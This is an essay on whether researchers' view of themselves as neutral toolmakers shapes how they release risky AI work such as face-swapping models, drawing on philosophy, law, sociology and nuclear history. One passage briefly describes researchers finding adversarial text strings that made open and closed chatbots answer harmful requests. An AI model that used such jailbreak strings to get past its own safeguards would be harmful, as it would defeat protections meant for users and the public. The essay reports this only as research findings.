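# How researchers' self-image as neutral toolmakers shapes decisions about releasing risky AI work

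## The neutral toolmaker self-image and the choices in releasing AI work

Researchers with a neutral toolmaker self-image see their job as making general-purpose tools, and they hold users, companies or governments responsible for how those tools are used. Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their work this way, partly because one model can serve purposes its makers never had in mind. The self-image matters most at release, when a team decides which parts of its research to share: the paper, the code, the data, the trained model or access to a running copy. It may change what researchers release, or they may mostly use it to explain choices they made for other reasons.

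*ALADDIN* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary case. It presents a face-swapping model, which puts the face from one photograph onto the person in another and keeps the second person's pose, expression, hair and lighting. The model makes a swap in 0.29 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, against 5.80 seconds for the best of the slower models they compared. Three of the four researchers work at Constructor University in Bremen, and the fourth works at Sumsub, an identity-verification company that also funded the project. In their impact statement, the section on the work's possible social consequences, they openly acknowledge that people can use face swapping to make deceptive or non-consensual images, and that a faster method makes this easier to do at scale. They went ahead because public tools already make convincing swaps, and because the people who screen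 for fakes need practice material at least as good as what attackers have.

The team published the paper and the code, but is restricting access to ALADDIN's weights, the numerical parameters that store what a model has learned. It first released an open detector that recognises ALADDIN's own output, with a warning that it is not a general deepfake detector. The weights will go only to researchers who accept terms against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content, an arrangement called gated access. ALADDIN would have had open weights if the team had let anyone download, run and modify them. The team describes its plan as a release in stages, although staged release more often means publishing smaller or less capable versions of a model first and watching for misuse before the next step.

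Restricting access to the weights may be less effective than it looks, because a skilled outsider who has the paper and the code might not need them. The team trained the model from which it derived its final versions in about four and a half hours on four graphics processors, with image collections that other face-swapping researchers already use.

Face swapping is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In much AI research, nobody can separate the two in the laboratory. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this the conflation problem. For example, the same technical achievement in convincing conversation can be used to support people or manipulate them. Calling work dual use leaves open who should answer for the harm. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), a proposal for more realistic face-swapped video, uses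 the term and concludes that removing a visible giveaway of fakes strengthens the builder's obligations. *VFace* (2026) aims to make face swapping more accessible "for all users". It acknowledges the risk of misuse and encourages the development of safeguards, but doesn't say who should develop them.

Some researchers go further and treat publication as a duty. *FSGAN* (2019), an earlier face-swapping paper, called it "of paramount importance" to publish such methods, so that others would build detectors and lawmakers would set clear policies. It added that suppressing the methods would leave them in the hands of a few and would not stop their development. This last point is a form of the inevitability argument, which holds that withholding work is pointless because someone else would produce or publish it anyway. *FSGANv2* (2022) repeated *FSGAN*'s passage almost word for word.

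### Three claims inside "it's only a tool"

People who call AI a tool often conflate three claims. The moral claim is that users are responsible for how they use AI. The tool claim is that an AI has no goals of its own and does what people direct it to do. The mechanism claim describes how the system works, usually as "just math".

An exchange from January 2026 shows how easily people move from calling AI a tool to holding its users responsible for misuse. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were making sexualised images of real people, some of them underage actresses. VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* reports that an account on the social network X compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, since a tool has no will and only carries out commands. Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences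 as someone who uploaded it, and Fortune (2026) reported that X then repeated this as its own position. The account made a claim about what Grok is, Musk answered with a claim about who is responsible, and neither explained how the second follows from the first. The pen comparison is also weak because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, Grok publishes its pictures directly on a social network and Photoshop does not, so a person could excuse the maker of Photoshop and still blame the company that runs Grok.

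The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen moved from the mechanism claim to the tool claim in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes. He wrote that AI is "math – code – computers" and that people build, own, use and control it, so it is a mistake to think it will develop a mind of its own. The passage would be odd support for the moral claim, because Andreessen lists builders first among the people in charge.

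Researchers can hold that AI is a tool without holding that its makers bear no responsibility for its use, and the reverse. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) makes the first claim and rejects the second. Its rules, drafted in 2010 at a retreat of two British research councils, describe robots as "simply tools". They also give designers and manufacturers a share of the responsibility alongside users and owners, and suggest a register, like the one for cars, so that an injured person can find a human to hold to account. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) explains that the wording reflects a worry that companies and governments might present robots as responsible in place of people. The drafters all favoured open-source software, but they still asked whether there are limits to what should be openly available.

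A person can accept the mechanism claim without accepting the tool claim. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and sceptics conclude that it is "just a next-token predictor". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply with a parody: evolution selects for offspring, so humans are "just next-child producers", yet nobody infers that humans are simple. A simple training objective can yield a complicated system, perhaps one that acquires intermediate objectives. Hussain and colleagues leave open whether language models have cognition, so their argument counters one bad reason for the tool claim but does not refute the claim itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that at the level where an AI only predicts, a brain does too.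 Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, separates what AI systems will do from whether they "truly think", and notes that a person can answer yes to one question and no to the other.

Someone can expect AI agents to develop goals of their own and still hold that whoever sets an agent running is morally responsible for what it does, much as a dog's owner, and usually not its breeder, is responsible when it bites. Many who make this moral claim rely on the value-neutrality thesis, the philosophical claim that technologies carry no values and that only their uses are good or bad. Even if that thesis is true, makers and sellers can still have duties. Boden and colleagues compare robots with knives and guns, which most societies permit and may still control.

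Researchers can agree that "AI is just a tool", or favour open release, without taking a position on who is responsible for a deepfake. *FSGAN* justifies open release by its consequences, such as better detectors and better-informed lawmakers, and a researcher who accepted full responsibility for their work could release it for all the same reasons.

### What a team can release, and to whom

In 2019, when harassers were already using face-swapping tools against journalists, Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the decision to release AI work into content, timing and distribution. They were trying to move beyond the choice between open and closed that public argument tends to focus on. Content ranges from a working system, through code, training data and trained models, to a paper with more or less detail. A team can publish at once, on a set date, after an outside event such as another group's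 replication, or in steps of increasing power. It can publish to everyone, to applicants it approves individually, or to a circle of trusted groups.

Some of these options came from computer security, where coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Ovadya and Whittlestone also quote Google describing a pre-publication review, in which the company weighed the work's benefits against its possible harms and asked how unusual the work was.

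They think timing matters because of what they call the access ratchet. Once a capability is easy to use and has benefited people who misuse it, it is much harder to deal with. Before then, it may go unused for years. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video, existed for three years without anyone building an easy-to-use product on it. A lack of misuse so far is therefore weak reassurance, because the technique may be hard to exploit or may only need a convenient app before people abuse it.

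*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options along a spectrum, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer puts it out | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
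| Hosted | Enter requests on the developer's site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs, sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, without every component behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect and reuse everything, including data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but the developer loses the means to stop misuse. Restricting access improves control but concentrates power in a few companies. Developers can gate access at several levels, though approved users can still share passwords or pass the files on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later. Licences are hard to enforce once a model is on someone else's machine. Solaiman,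 citing a study of an open-source deepfake project, adds that people may come to see safety controls as futile.

Face-generation teams in 2026 made very different choices about release. *FaithfulFaces* (2026), a system for making videos of a given person, kept its weights and training data private and offered no public interface. *DreamID-V* (2026) was released under a click-through licence that forbids malicious uses and requires users to get consent from any identifiable person before publishing. *Loki* (2026), a paper on animating portraits, describes plans to post code and weights after acceptance, with terms of use. Its answer to a conference checklist question about safeguards was nonetheless "N/A", on the ground that nothing had been released at submission.

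The gradient is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a similar spectrum and separates open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish training code and data. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can't always use a released model. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, which many researchers couldn't afford. But a model can quickly become easier to use. Developers have built simple apps on top of image generators, and people have used them to make intimate images without consent, including images of minors. Researchers who publish something only experts can run therefore can't assume that only experts will be able to run it a year later.

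Developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes this and proposes that regulators administer the tiers. For now, researchers' and companies' beliefs about their own responsibility can affect what they decide.

### Four hypotheses about what the self-image does

The self-image could make a researcher perceive less risk. Someone who thinks of a model as a general tool may picture the typical user without considering the harasser. If this happens, researchers who hold the self-image strongly should give lower estimates of misuse than colleagues who know the work equally well. The best test would be an experiment that brings the toolmaker role to mind for some participants and then asks everyone to judge the same project. A correlation alone would be weak evidence, because people who already see little danger may find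 the self-image comfortable. The statement in *ALADDIN* names the misuse, but this is only slight evidence against the hypothesis because naming a risk doesn't show how large the team thought it was.

Alternatively, the researcher may see the danger clearly but hold others responsible for it. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid blaming themselves. Playing down harm would lower perceived risk, while shifting responsibility would leave it unchanged. If people gave realistic, even alarming, estimates of misuse but rated their own responsibility as low, that would be evidence of a shift. The *DreamID-V* licence fits this pattern. So does Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, in which the developers of the program Faceswap write that they are "very troubled" by unethical uses and support building tools that people can use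 ethically. Both could equally be honest attempts to reduce harm. It would help to know whether a team enforces its terms, and whether it would still release the next version after learning that users ignored them.

The decision may also come first, for career, commercial or competitive reasons, with the claim that tools are neutral added to justify it. If so, the stated reasons should change when convenient while the decision stays the same, and release should follow incentives. A company would praise openness while it trails its rivals, then warn of misuse once it has a product to protect. A single case rarely shows whether the belief or the decision came first. Solaiman notes that developers withhold code and training details for reasons of competition, intellectual property and misuse, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. Sumsub sells identity checks, so it has a business interest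 in research on fakes whatever its staff believe about responsibility. Lawfare recounts that Musk's account of Grok shifted within two weeks from users' liability to "adversarial hacking" and bugs that the company would fix. That looks like a search for an excuse, though the two explanations are compatible and Musk speaks as an owner, not as a researcher. The reused passage in *FSGANv2* could be a stock formula or a firm belief.

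Alternatively, the self-image may have little effect on release decisions. Ovadya and Whittlestone trace disagreements about release to how much people value openness, how they compare the risk of misuse with the risk of concentrated power, whether they think withholding works, and whether they expect a greater need for caution later. Two researchers with the same idea of their job could differ on all of these. Solaiman found that large companies had increasingly closed their systems since GPT-2, while smaller organisations founded on openness supplied most of the open ones. Differences between employers may be enough to explain this pattern, without individual psychology. Solaiman also gives personal values about openness a large role, but a person can value openness without thinking of themselves as a neutral toolmaker. This hypothesis would gain support if the self-image stopped predicting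 release once a study accounted for employer, field and beliefs about whether withholding works. Evidence against it would be colleagues in one laboratory, under the same rules and with the same estimate of the danger, releasing different things according to how they see their job.

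## Philosophical and sociological theories of the scientist's neutrality

Engineers and scientists often state the value-neutrality thesis as if it were obvious, and few philosophers have tried to prove it. Joseph Pitt is the main exception. In his 2014 chapter *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, he defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. If he is right, people can have values but objects can't.

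### Whether a tool can contain a value

Pitt was partly answering the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* made some low bridges on Long Island famous. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses wanted them too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport couldn't reach the beaches. Pitt asks where the racism is in the blueprint. Arrows mark the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page shows that only one of these numbers expresses a value. Many other people also shaped those roads. Pitt argues that even if the bridges did contain these people's values, nobody could tell which were Moses's, so it adds nothing to say that the bridges contain values.

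Later scholars disputed the evidence about Moses's motives. Another of Winner's examples doesn't depend on bad intentions and is closer to the situation of researchers. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which cost more than $50,000 and so suited only large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. These figures don't separate the harvester's effect from other changes, such as the end of the programme that brought in Mexican farmworkers in 1964. When critics sued, the university replied that accepting their complaint would mean giving up all research with a potential practical use. Winner argued, without accusing the researchers of a plot, that the machine's size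 and price favoured some farmers over others before anyone had decided how to use it.

In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) look for artifacts whose function is hard to separate from a moral value. Their main example is the sea dike. Engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, so safety is part of a dike's function. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, which can help feed someone or kill someone. The paper also distinguishes between the value designers intend, the value a design embodies and the value people realise in use. For example, a speed bump embodies road safety even if someone puts it on a racetrack to make the driving harder.

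Their account is less critical of AI researchers than one might expect from a rebuttal of the neutrality thesis, because most general-purpose models are more like knives than dikes. A film studio and a blackmailer can use a face-swapping model such as ALADDIN equally well. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that accounts based on designers' intentions make an artifact's values hard to know and can't explain how they change. He suggests looking instead at which actions an artifact makes more likely. That would count against a face-swapping model if its release made impersonation more common, whatever its makers intended.

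In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller answers Pitt's question about the blueprint more directly. He says people can find the values in an artifact by asking why it has its features. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there. On Miller's principle, an artifact embodies a value if its function carries that value, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. An app that only undresses people in photographs would be hard to defend as neutral on this test. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring*, the proposal for removing a visible giveaway from face-swapped video, would probably be easier to defend, because film editors want to remove the flaw as much as forgers do.

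Pitt also argues that because every human decision involves values, artifacts carry their makers' values only in a trivial sense, if at all. Miller replies that this isn't trivial, because artifacts last. If Winner is right about Moses, the bridges kept people from the beach long after public opinion had turned against segregation. Organisations also keep old computer systems for decades because nobody fully understands them any more. In 2016, for example, the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers and eight-inch floppy disks. Miller's argument partly applies to open weights too. A developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so its choices about training data continue to affect them after it has changed its mind, although other people can alter a model much more easily than a bridge.

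Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, criticizes both Miller's argument and Pitt's, and is clearer about what the dispute can settle. The strong neutrality thesis says that no artifact can embody a moral value. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes the thesis but doesn't show whether any other tool embodies one. A researcher can therefore agree that gas chambers and sea dikes embody values and still think that a language model doesn't, but can't assume this without examining the model and how people use it. Heyndels also considers unintended harms. A camera that tracks white faces but loses Black ones works against fairness whatever its designers intended, and they may be to blame for not knowing about the flaw.

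### Neutral tools and careless makers

Pitt is the main defender of the thesis that no tool contains values, but this thesis doesn't imply that toolmakers are blameless. He wants to stop people from blaming machines for what people do, and he thinks that engineers can't make decisions without relying on values. In the case of a bridge, he finds the values in the designers' decisions rather than in the bridge itself. His position therefore doesn't support a researcher who calls a model neutral to avoid responsibility.

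The thesis is attractive partly because, as John Danaher notes in an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, it seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the ill effects of what they make. Miller describes the extreme case of Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trials, Speer presented himself as an architect who dealt with technical matters and left politics to others. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, and that the work's apparent moral neutrality had left them without scruples. Speer had a reputation to repair, so his account is weak evidence of what the technicians thought, but it does show that a manager could find it useful for his workers to believe their work was morally neutral.

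People who conclude that toolmakers are blameless because tools are neutral are assuming that if the user is to blame, the maker isn't. But blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them, so a getaway driver, for example, is no less guilty because the robber is fully guilty.

The law of negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness, doesn't make this assumption. Abungu (2026) explains that defendants are liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result of their breach of duty, since it would be unfair to punish people for freak accidents. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. An AI developer may be liable if it negligently develops, stores or releases a system that injures people or damages property. A court can decide whether a developer was negligent without asking whether the product contains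 values. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a customer who has just threatened to stab a neighbour is careless even if the knife has no defects.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence law is flexible enough to deal with general-purpose models. An abstract of the article in The ALI Adviser lists ways developers might cause serious harm, including open-source releases and giving a model with no defects to the wrong person. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the common assumption that an open-source label brings immunity, comparing it to a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. People who give something away still have to take care, even if the gift is generous and useful.

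Foreseeability also protects makers when they couldn't have predicted the harm. Abungu expects developers whose autonomous agents cause harm to say they couldn't have imagined the outcome, and sometimes this will be true. The ALADDIN team could hardly say this about impersonation, which its own impact statement describes. But the duties that *Lawfare* describes are more limited for emotional and reputational harm, which is much of what sexual deepfakes cause, so a team could be morally careless without being legally liable.

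*Responsibility follows control* divides responsibility by stage. Model developers are responsible for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. On this view, researchers can fairly say that they don't control much of what happens later, but they are responsible for release because they do control it.

The maker of FakeApp, a program that let people with little technical skill produce deepfakes, said, "I don't think it's right to condemn the technology itself," because people could use it for good or bad. Quinn and Colaner, in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis* (2020), hold him morally responsible, along with the creators of two similar programs, Faceswap and DeepFaceLab. They argue that a technology is neutral only if its potential benefits are comparable to its potential harms, and that deepfakes fail this test. Pitt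 would reject the test because it makes neutrality depend on benefits and harms. Quinn and Colaner also don't measure either. They could argue more simply that FakeApp's creator had less excuse than most because Reddit users were already sharing face-swapped pornography when the program appeared, so he could foresee what people would do with it.

### How sure a team must be before it publishes

The value-free ideal holds that moral and political values should play no part in the core of scientific reasoning. These values may affect which questions scientists study and how they treat the people in their experiments, but not whether they accept a hypothesis. A researcher who holds this ideal could think that judging whether a model is safe is a purely technical task, and that the moral questions come afterwards and are for others to answer.

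The philosopher Richard Rudner argued against this ideal in 1953 with what is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner thought that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Miller gives the example of a new, cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings. The more engineers care about safety relative to cost, the more proof they will ask for before they call it safe.

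AI teams face the same problem when they test a model before release. Suppose a team tries 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. Even if the requests fairly represent what users will ask, a model that complies 3% of the time would pass this test about once in twenty attempts. That might be good enough if the worst outcome is a rude poem, but not if the requests are about poisoning a water supply.

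Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe model and *B* the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. A team that wants to minimise expected losses should release the model when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the team should release only if *p* is below 10%. If *H* is 99 times *B*, *p* must be below 1%. Two teams that agree on every test result and both put *p* at 5% could therefore make opposite decisions because they weigh *H* against *B* differently.

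Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. That argument is not decisive, because scientists can give a range or describe how unsure they are. Jeffrey's division of labour also has a practical problem in AI, because it requires someone else to make the decision, and developers make nearly all release decisions themselves.

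Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed cancer. A pathologist who calls the borderline slides harmless makes regulators more likely to underestimate the danger. People who test AI models make similar choices when they decide whether a half-useful answer counts as harmful, or how long to spend trying to break the safeguards.

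Douglas argued that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. A company's wish to beat a rival, for example, is no reason to think its model is safe. She also argued that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, which includes thinking about the foreseeable results of a mistake.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that decisions about open weights should depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, not on ideology or precedent. Someone still has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Even a researcher who thinks a model has no values of its own makes this judgement whenever they release one as safe.

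### The arithmetic of "someone else will release it"

A team may accept responsibility for foreseeable harm and still defend releasing its work with the inevitability argument, that someone else would release something similar anyway.

Suppose that a tool would cause 100 harmful incidents a year. If a team releases it now, it causes 300 over the next three years. If the team withholds it, there is an 80% chance that a rival releases the same tool after six months, causing 250 incidents in the remaining two and a half years, and a 20% chance that nobody ever releases it. The expected number is then 0.8 × 250, or 200. Releasing now therefore adds 100 expected incidents, a third of the 300 it would add if there were no rival.

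Of the 100 added incidents, 40 come from the six-month head start in cases where the rival releases (0.8 × 50). The other 60 come from the chance that the rival never releases (0.2 × 300). A team that calls the tool inevitable treats a probability of 0.8 as 1, so it would count only 50 added incidents, half the true figure.

The general formula for the added incidents is *r*[*T* − *p*(*T* − *d*)], where *r* is the number of incidents a year, *T* is the number of years, *p* is now the probability that the rival releases, and *d* is the rival's delay in years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

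| Assumption | Expected incidents if the team withholds | Incidents added by releasing now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 200 | 100 |
| The rival is certain to release after six months | 250 | 50 |
| The rival has a 0.5 probability of releasing | 125 | 175 |
| The rival would need only one month | 233 | 67 |
| The rival would need two years | 80 | 220 |
| The rival's safeguards would halve the incidents | 100 | 200 |
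| There is no rival | 0 | 300 |

If the two tools are equally harmful, the team's release adds no harm only if the rival is certain to release its own tool immediately. If the rival is certain to release but needs six months, the team's release still adds 50 incidents.

The relevant probability is the chance of a rival release *if the team withholds its work*. This could be much lower than the overall chance, because rivals can learn from the team's paper. If a rival would have a 0.8 chance of succeeding with the paper and 0.5 without it, the added harm is at least 175, not 100. In that case, the tool looks inevitable partly because the team publishes.

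A rival could also be more reckless. If its version caused 150 incidents a year, withholding would lead to 300 expected incidents, the same as releasing now. This assumes the team's release would keep people from using the rival's version, but in practice people may use both.

The benefits shrink in the same way. If a rival would probably provide the tool six months later, a team that releases it now adds only a third of the good the tool does over the three years, and only a third of the harm. A team that discounts the harms because release is inevitable can't take full credit for the benefits.

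This method gives a strange answer when several teams act at once. Suppose two teams release identical tools on the same day, and each would have done so regardless of the other. By this method, neither adds any incidents, though together they cause 300. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Face-swapping teams that cite the tools already public are in a similar position, since each may add little but together they have produced those tools.

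### The case for open release

There are serious arguments for openness. Researchers usually mention scrutiny first, because outsiders who have the weights can look for faults that the developer missed or preferred not to report. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available language models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed commercial chatbots, so the openness of some models exposed a weakness in others. It also gave attackers a way to exploit that weakness, and whether the benefit outweighed the risk depends on how quickly developers could respond.

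Open tools can help people build defences too. Andreas Rössler and colleagues made *FaceForensics++* (2019), a collection of fakes for training detectors, by altering 1,000 videos with four face-manipulation methods, two of them from publicly available code. Openness also makes replication easier, because a downloaded model stays the same. A commercial developer can change or withdraw a hosted model without warning, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on it.

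A broader argument for open weights concerns power. If only a few companies hold the most capable systems, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Governments and researchers can check the companies' statements only with their permission. Someone who finds this more dangerous than widespread misuse has a reason to favour open weights even for a model that will certainly help some criminals.

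These arguments weigh consequences and don't depend on technology being neutral. Believing that a tool is neutral gives nobody a reason to publish it, since its owner could just as well sell it or withhold it. The argument about power is even in tension with the neutrality thesis, because it rests on the claim that the way people build and distribute a technology favours some groups over others, much as Winner argued about the tomato harvester.

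Because these arguments are about consequences, evidence can defeat them in a particular case. If open release of the tool in the example added 100 incidents but led to detectors that prevented 150, it would do more good than harm. But if gated access gave most of the same researchers what they needed, only the extra benefit of open release would count in its favor. *Beyond the Binary* objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for it are safe. This is a fair criticism of people who never ask about consequences, but not of researchers who have compared them and expect openness to do more good.

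### What scientists gain from calling themselves neutral

Some researchers value openness mainly because they think science requires it, rather than because of its consequences or a belief that tools are neutral. The sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science in 1942. Scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their findings, put the search for knowledge above private gain and subject every claim to organised doubt. Merton called the norm of sharing "communism" and treated secrecy as its opposite. A researcher who follows it may publish a risky method out of professional duty while fully accepting that tools have politics and that makers share the blame, so a self-image as a neutral toolmaker would not explain the decision.

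Scientists don't always follow these norms. In the early 1970s Ian Mitroff repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that they also defended secrecy and strong personal commitment to a theory as useful to science. So when researchers appeal to the norm of openness, it helps to know whether they also follow it when secrecy would benefit them.

In a 1983 article, Thomas Gieryn looked at what scientists gain from such descriptions of themselves. He introduced the term boundary-work for the way scientists draw the line between science and other activities to suit their needs. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed the practical usefulness of science when he compared it with religion, but stressed the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

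Gieryn's most relevant case is a dispute about publication. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military and considered tighter controls. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered in 1982 that open scientific communication played only a small part in the loss of technology. Gieryn observed that the panel's report separated science from technology, which put the problem largely outside science. He concluded that when scientists want to protect their autonomy, they draw the boundary of science so that outsiders get the blame for the consequences of scientists' work.

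This fits the hypothesis that researchers decide first and appeal to neutrality afterwards, but doesn't prove it. A description can suit a profession and still be true, and the panel may have been right about the Soviets. Tyndall's example suggests a better test. If a laboratory told investors that its model would transform the world, but told a court that it was an ordinary tool, the change of audience would explain the difference better than any settled belief. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway has similarly accused his own field of calling itself apolitical because it is convenient.

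Most people feel bad when they break their moral standards. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes eight ways they avoid this feeling. They appeal to a higher purpose, use harmless-sounding words, or compare their conduct with something worse. They shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group. They can also ignore or play down the harm, think of the victims as less than human, or blame the victims.

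Bandura's categories of moral disengagement are easy to find in arguments about AI. "Users are responsible" shifts responsibility, "everyone in the field publishes" spreads it, and "dual use" can sound milder than "useful to blackmailers". But the categories describe the form of an excuse, not whether it is a bad one. A careful argument that open release will save lives also appeals to a higher purpose, and a correct estimate that the danger is small also plays it down. Questionnaire studies have linked moral disengagement to behaviour. Bandura and colleagues, for example, found in 1996 that Italian schoolchildren with higher scores were also more aggressive, but a correlation doesn't show which came first. Better evidence would be researchers accepting an excuse for their own release and rejecting the same excuse from a competitor.

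Erin Cech's 2014 study of American engineering students suggests that people may acquire the self-image of a neutral toolmaker in training. Cech used surveys of more than 300 students who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College in 2003. The students were surveyed each year and again about 18 months after graduating. They rated the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities, of understanding the consequences of technology, and of understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure covered their social consciousness, such as their wish to help society.

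Engineering students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their education, and Cech found no recovery after they started work. She attributes the fall to a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers treat social questions as separate from, and less important than, real engineering. Students who thought their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues tended to care more about public welfare.

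Because Cech followed the same students over time, her results can't be explained by older students coming from a less idealistic generation, but students may lose some idealism anyway as they get older and start to look for jobs. The link with programmes is also hard to interpret, since students who care about ethics may be quicker to notice it in their courses. Cech measured what students considered important, not whether they called technology neutral or what they later released. Her results make it plausible that training encourages the toolmaker self-image, but they don't connect that self-image to decisions about risky work.

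### Doubt among the people closest to the technology

Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missiles suggests that learning to see themselves as toolmakers need not stop researchers from noticing the dangers of their tools. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed many of the people who had designed missile guidance systems and studied how sure different groups were that the missiles would hit their targets. The insiders who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Outsiders who distrusted the military or preferred other weapons had even stronger doubts. The most confident people were between these two groups. They were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough.

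If the same pattern holds in AI, the researchers who build a model should be more aware of its faults than the managers who sell it or the developers who build products on it. A survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London gives this some support. But Myanna Lahsen, who spent several years among climate modellers in the United States, reported in 2005 that some of them were too confident in their own models. They had put years of work into the models, and a modeller who builds one component depends on other people's work for the rest. Few people understand every part of a large AI system either, so a researcher can be an insider for one component and a trusting user of the others.

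MacKenzie's designers also doubted specifically whether the missile would be as accurate as specified. AI researchers may similarly doubt a model's accuracy or reliability, but we can infer little from those doubts about how they judge misuse. A researcher who works on face-swapping can know every lighting condition in which the model fails without ever having thought about what a harasser would do with it when it works.

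## Historical records from nuclear physics and cryptography

Early in 1939, before anyone knew whether nuclear fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) could power a bomb, a handful of physicists began to worry about what governments would do with it. They argued by letter and telegram about whether to publish, and much of that correspondence survives. It is better evidence of their reasons than most of what scientists have since said about dangerous research, because they wrote it before they knew the outcome.

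### Why the French published in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard tried to control the idea from the start. Szilard patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money and thought his reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science. Even the scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries generally agreed.

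Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed Fermi to say how likely a chain reaction was. Fermi said about 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% wasn't a remote possibility if they might die of it. In Szilard's view, he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the danger and Szilard thought it meant taking precautions. They had the same evidence but disagreed about how likely a disaster had to be before they should act, which is the kind of judgement Rudner said scientists couldn't avoid.

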